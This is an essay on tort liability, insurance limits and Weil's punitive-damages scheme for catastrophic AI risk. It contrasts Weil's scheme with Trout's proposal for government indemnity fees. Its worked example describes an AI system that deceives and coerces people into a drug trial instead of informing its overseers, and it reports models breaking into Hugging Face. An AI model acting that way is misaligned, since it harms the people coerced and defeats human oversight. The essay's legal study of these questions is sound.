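The company could not pay victims $1.75 trillion. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and the price reflects the profits buyers expect. If a catastrophe led governments to withdraw the company's models, those expected profits would fall sharply just as the claims arrived. The company could sell new shares only at the fallen price, and its existing shareholders would owe victims nothing beyond what they had already invested. Trout notes that the other assets of AI start-ups are mostly know-how and staff, and staff can leave. A bankruptcy court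 could give victims shares in a reorganised company, but those would also be worth far less than before. Even without an accident, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). The fall cut more than $250 billion from the first-day valuation. By 4 December the shares had recovered to about 45% above the offer price.

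Market value matters more for deterrence than for compensation. Shareholders who expect an accident to destroy a trillion-dollar company have a strong reason to want the accident prevented, even if victims would never receive the trillion dollars. Trout makes a related criticism of the standard model, which counts an injurer's present assets but not its future profits. In the running example, a company with $81 billion at stake would not buy the $1 billion precaution under either liability rule, while one with $1.75 trillion at stake would buy it under both. Which figure is more accurate depends on how much of its future value the company expects to lose after an accident.

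Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main problem for the leading developers, and that competition and overconfidence matter more. But the claim about judgment-proofness depends on the $20 billion test. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, about half of it lost output and the rest the value they put on deaths and ill health. The table compares the money available with a harm of that size.

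| Sum | Billions of dollars | Share of the Covid-19 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers of US nuclear cover | 16 | 0.1% |
| Trout's limit for one insured company | 20 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's share offering | 81 | 0.5% |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers (Trout) | 1,100 | 7% |
| Anthropic's market value after its first day | 1,750 | 11% |

Courts would not order an injurer to pay the whole $16 trillion, since tort law often denies claims by people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. Even if liability were half that sum, every AI company would be judgment-proof against a harm on the scale of a pandemic.

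### What insurers will cover

Insurers currently offer AI developers far less than $20 billion. In the latest report, from October 2025, OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives (insurers they would own), which would set money aside without adding any from outside. Specialist insurers, including AIUC, offer their clients at most $25 million to $50 million.

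More than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed to exclude AI from future policies for businesses that use it, most of them using standard wording that became available in January 2026. W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven allegation could be enough to remove cover. In July 2026 the company that drafts the standard forms confirmed it was preparing exclusions for AI agents as well. State regulators have approved most of the requests, but insurers do not have to use the exclusions. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

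CSIS expects the exclusions to become normal at the next round of renewals. Fathom, which sponsored its study, promotes the independent verification organisations that the study recommends. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey disagreed in May 2026, arguing that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber risks. They may be right about everyday losses, but Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude catastrophic losses from war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

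Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Such a clause does not bind people outside the contract, who can still sue in tort. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies had no contract. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, and by September OpenAI had not agreed.

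### The law in late 2026

Compulsory liability insurance for AI developers remains a proposal in the United States. The main state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the law limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. This limit applies to fines for breaking the statute and does not cap the damages that victims can claim in tort, but a $1 million fine would do little to deter a company of Anthropic's size. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that put more weight on liability.

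New York has a similar law, and Illinois followed in July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports could in time give insurers some of the kind of data they lacked when covering cyber risks.

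Some states are moving to reduce liability for developers that submit to outside checks. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 will let the state license up to five verification organisations from July 2027, and their findings will carry defined weight as evidence in civil cases. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would go further. It would presume a verified company not liable for harms of the kind its verifier had checked, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as concealing a material risk. This presumption would weaken the incentive to take care even against harms the company could easily pay for.

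The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU members must apply from 9 December 2026, extends liability for defective products to software, including AI systems.

In October 2026, US Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A week later, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, setting up disputes over who would pay. Senate negotiators had already drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

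The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so the wording of such a provision could determine whether victims keep their ordinary right to sue a developer.

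## Weil's argument for punitive damages

Insurance, asset requirements and shared liability raise the largest harm a developer could pay for, but none comes close to covering a loss on the scale of a pandemic, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens, in lawsuits over smaller accidents.

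Weil argues that much of the expected harm from AI may come from events after which no court could collect an award, because the victims are dead, the legal system has collapsed or the loss exceeds everything the developer and its insurers own. He calls this *uninsurable risk*. A developer that paid in full for every *practically compensable harm*, meaning harm small enough for a victim to collect an award, would therefore pay for only part of the risk it creates. But some of these smaller accidents have the same causes as a catastrophe would. If a court awards punitive damages after such an accident for the catastrophe that might have happened, the developer pays for the uninsurable risk while victims can still collect.

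The extra payment would take the form of *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensatory damages to punish or deter.

Weil hasn't settled where uninsurable risk begins. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says the largest insurance policies seem to be around $10 billion, but his paper set the threshold at $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for a developer that proved it could buy more coverage. With a $1 trillion threshold, the $500 billion catastrophe in the running example would count as insurable, even though the firm with $50 billion could pay for only a tenth of it.

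### From escaped liability to unrealised risk

Polinsky and Shavell make the economic case for such awards in *Punitive Damages* (1998). They argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If victims successfully sue one time in four, the injurer should pay four times the harm when they do, so that on average it pays for all the harm it does.

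That multiplier can't work for extinction, because the chance of collecting is zero. Weil would therefore impose punitive damages for *warning shots*, smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a similar scheme, in which a fixed formula increased damages according to how many dangerous features on a checklist were present in an accident. Weil told AXRP that he found the formula arbitrary and would rather have juries estimate the risk itself.

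Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, and instead of telling its human overseers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of the participants fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system would follow its instructions, but could not have been sure that a failure would be this limited.

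Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

The table defines the terms and applies them to an invented case.

| Term | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct | $80 billion |
| CP | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $10 million |
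| CT | Total expected compensable harm from the same conduct | $200 million |
| EP/EA | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk for this plaintiff's injury, divided by the average for all compensable harms | 0.5 |
| S | This plaintiff's punitive damages | $2 billion |

The $80 billion figure is based on a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people and a value of $10 million per life, roughly what US regulators use. It leaves out future generations.

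The elasticity EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms. In the invented case, the plaintiff suffered a twentieth of the harm, and precautions against this injury would do half as much as average to prevent extinction. The plaintiff therefore receives a fortieth of N, or 200 times the compensatory award.

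Weil suggests estimating N by testing how likely a system is to be capable of causing each kind of catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. The total would be a minimum, since the tests would miss some possibilities. Courts should base the estimate on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. An accident makes it more likely that the system was dangerous, but the developer did not have that evidence then.

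### When a warning shot is unlikely

Weil is less consistent about CT. He defines it as *expected* harm, but proposes to estimate it from the harm the system has *actually* done, assuming that the developer will withdraw the system after an accident. The two can differ greatly. If a system has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $200 million of compensable harm, and no chance of causing any other compensable harm, its expected compensable harm is $20 million, but its actual compensable harm after the accident is $200 million.

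| | CT as expected harm | CT as harm done |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total punitive damages if the accident happens | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| Average charge to the developer | $80 billion | $8 billion |

Only the first reading charges the developer for all of N. It also fits Weil's rule that courts should assess N as of the decision to train or deploy. But it requires awards of ten times N when the accident happens, and the judgment-proof problem returns if the developer can't pay that much.

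The scheme can still greatly improve a developer's incentives. In the running example, the catastrophe has a 1% chance of occurring and would cause $500 billion in harm, so N is $5 billion. If a warning shot has a 10% chance of occurring, punitive damages must total $50 billion, which is exactly what the firm can pay. The $1 billion precaution would halve N and save the firm about $2.5 billion on average, so the firm would take it, though it would otherwise skip it under either liability rule. The scheme works here because a warning shot is ten times as likely as the catastrophe, so the firm's assets are at risk ten times as often.

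If the chance of a warning shot were only 2%, the awards would have to total $250 billion, but the firm's expected loss from them would be at most $1 billion, or 2% of its assets. Even if the precaution halved the chance of a warning shot as well as the chance of a catastrophe, it would save the firm only about $0.75 billion in all, so the firm would not take it.

The scheme reaches its limit much sooner for extinction risks. At $10 million per life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. Even if a developer could pay out $1.75 trillion, Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading, damages could charge it in full for an extinction risk of at most about 1 in 46,000, and only if a warning shot were certain. With a 10% chance of a warning shot, the limit is about 1 in 460,000. A developer taking a larger risk would still fear losing everything, though it would gain nothing from a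 precaution that reduced the awards but still left them above its assets.

Insurance would not necessarily help. California and New York bar liability policies from paying punitive damages, on the view that wrongdoers should bear their own punishment, though many other states allow it. Such a ban would undermine Weil's insurance requirement, because an insurer that never paid punitive damages would have no financial reason to care about N. The ban makes less sense if punitive damages no longer depend on serious wrongdoing, but lifting it would not make $800 billion of cover available.

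### What the law would have to change

Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems as an *abnormally dangerous activity*. The law applies strict liability to such activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. Weil thinks victims will struggle to prove negligence, because they would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and nobody may know how to make the system safe.

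Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disagrees. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he notes that courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. An influential summary of US tort law also excludes activities in common usage, which would make the doctrine harder to apply as powerful models spread. He thinks releasing an unsafe model can be negligent, just as it can be negligent to sell a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take.

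Weil adds that negligence gives better incentives near insolvency, as in Shavell's model. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can choose between a release with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything after either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Weil's punitive damages would in theory give it a reason, because N would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other.

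Weil's scheme needs punitive damages as well as strict liability. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. Its listed provisions do not include punitive damages for risks that never materialised. The thresholds would also exclude many warning shots, such as a clinical trial that harmed a few hundred patients.

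Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement, since a developer can escape paying for a catastrophe whether or not it was malicious or reckless. Calandrillo (2012) made the same argument earlier for tort law in general. Ramakrishnan thinks that even under existing law, a company would risk punitive damages if it defended a release by saying it could not reduce a serious known danger.

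Basing damages on harm that has not happened would be a larger change, and Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that it has no precedent. He would also change how the law values death. In almost every US state, relatives can sue for what they lost, and the estate can sue for losses before the death, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. If courts applied these rules literally, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that they would, but he would prefer a statute that settled the matter.

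Weil told AXRP that judges are unlikely to make these changes to punitive damages, since they had not followed Polinsky and Shavell's recommendations either. A legislature could announce the rules before the first accident, when they would do the most good. But Weil concedes that when legislatures reform tort law, they almost always limit liability. He hopes that if politicians come to consider banning or pausing the most dangerous AI work, making developers pay for the risk will look moderate by comparison.

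### Constitutional limits

A statute would not remove the constitutional obstacles. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a jury's award of $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that also owed $1 million in compensation. The Court set no rigid limit but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The ratio in the invented case is 200 to 1.

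The Court was willing to compare punitive damages with "harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff", which includes a risk that did not materialise only if it was a risk to the plaintiff. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a life valued at $10 million is an expected loss of $10, so almost all of the $80 billion represents risk to other people.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) poses a problem for that. A smoker's widow had won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit, partly because the defendant has no chance to defend itself against their claims. A jury may still consider harm to others when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was.

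Weil thinks a statute might meet the Court's concern about fair notice, since developers would know in advance what they might owe. A statute alone would not resolve the problem *Philip Morris* poses. A future court might distinguish that case because a developer could dispute the estimate of N at trial, or because a risk differs from injuries that strangers have already suffered. Before an award of $2 billion could stand, the Court would have to accept a distinction of this kind and also relax its limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Calandrillo argues that the limit makes no economic sense and should be abolished, but it is still the law.

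### Juries, missing warnings and hidden accidents

Even experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction, so a jury may be unable to estimate N. Weil replies that juries already set damages for pain and suffering after hearing from experts, and that their estimates can be rough as long as they are unbiased, because deterrence depends on the amount a developer expects to pay.

That works if the developer can pay every award. Suppose N is $80 billion, a warning shot is certain, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $140 billion. The average award equals N, but a firm with $100 billion would pay either $20 billion or $100 billion, an average of only $60 billion. For a firm that may be unable to pay, random errors in awards weaken deterrence even if they are unbiased.

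Weil concedes that a catastrophe might also come without any warning shot, and he repeats the point in a blog post for LawAI. He told AXRP that the scheme can work with few warning shots, or even none, as long as developers expect that one is likely. A developer that feared punitive damages might work hard enough on safety to avoid them. But if a developer thinks a dangerous system will either behave well or succeed in doing something terrible, the scheme gives it little reason for caution. Weil accepts that other policies would have to deal with that case.

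Developers might also eliminate the small accidents and leave the large risk in place. Their incentive to do so depends on whether CT means the harm done or the expected harm. If courts used harm done, reducing the chance of a warning shot from 10% to 1% would cut the average charge in the earlier example from $8 billion to $0.8 billion, without changing the risk of extinction. If courts used expected harm, the average charge would in theory stay at $80 billion, but the award after an accident would have to rise to $8 trillion. No developer could pay that, so developers would still profit from making an accident less likely.

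Weil responds by giving heavy weight to elasticity, so that the largest awards are for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This helps if some accidents are much more closely connected to the catastrophe than others, but not if the connection is weak for all of them. Because the formula compares each injury with the average, every injury would then have a relative elasticity of about 1, and the developer could avoid the whole charge by preventing accidents that have little to do with extinction.

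Ramakrishnan raises the related worry that liability may discourage developers from investigating or disclosing risks, because plaintiffs can use the records of thorough testing against them. Weil's rule partly guards against this by counting what the developer should have known as well as what it knew, but a court may find it hard to determine what an unperformed test would have shown. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to look for harms or report them. These damages would be easier to apply because a court would not have to estimate the chance of extinction.

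### Tort law and regulation

The debate over punitive damages is part of a wider one about how much governments should rely on tort law. In 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments introduced meaningful regulation. Weil replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. He also argued that it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which have most of the expertise. He does not oppose safety rules, but wants any new law to state that it preserves the right to sue.

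Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024 he wrote that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In his 2026 article he says they are now emerging, and that government bodies or independent experts urgently need the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks. His main reasons are that developers have an incentive to avoid finding evidence of risks and that liability is weak when a company could not pay. He adds that a company facing ruin after one accident might take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

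That last danger could be serious under Weil's scheme. A warning shot might leave a developer facing claims larger than its assets while it still had the staff and computers to train another model. A court could not stop the developer from gambling on that model merely by threatening to award more money, but a regulator with the power to halt training could.

### Government as insurer of last resort

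Trout doubts that punitive damages would make developers much more careful. Warning shots may be hard to find, and courts' estimates of how closely they relate to a catastrophe would vary widely from case to case. A developer facing such unpredictable awards might consider it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety research.

He would rather make developers buy indemnity from the government. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected cost of a disaster. A government agency would put a value on each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each kind is.

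The survey would pay people more for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most others to answer honestly would then earn the most by doing the same. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Some of the fees would fund safety research, and the government would contribute more to projects that many developers supported.

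The fee would avoid several problems with Weil's scheme. The developer would owe it with or without a warning shot, and would have to pay before training began. A firm with $50 billion that owed an $80 billion fee could not go ahead, whereas under Weil's scheme it could train the model and go bankrupt if an accident happened. The fee is also not punitive damages, so the limits in *State Farm* and *Philip Morris* would not apply. Trout notes that a government is judgment-proof too if everyone dies. That would make the promise of compensation worthless, but it would not weaken the incentive from a fee already paid.

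The effect on care would depend on how the government set the fee. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they were based on a reactor's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. He recommends basing the fee on computing power, which has the same weakness unless the survey also accounts for each developer's precautions.

Weil told AXRP that he prefers liability to a tax on AI because nobody can assess a system's risk well enough when a developer deploys it, and an accident provides better information. But his formula requires a court to estimate N as of the decision to train or deploy, which is much the same estimate that the official who sets Trout's fee must make. The accident may reveal what the developer knew or should have known, and a lawsuit can force the developer to hand over internal documents. Trout's survey would lack that evidence,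 but it would produce an estimate before the developer trained the model.
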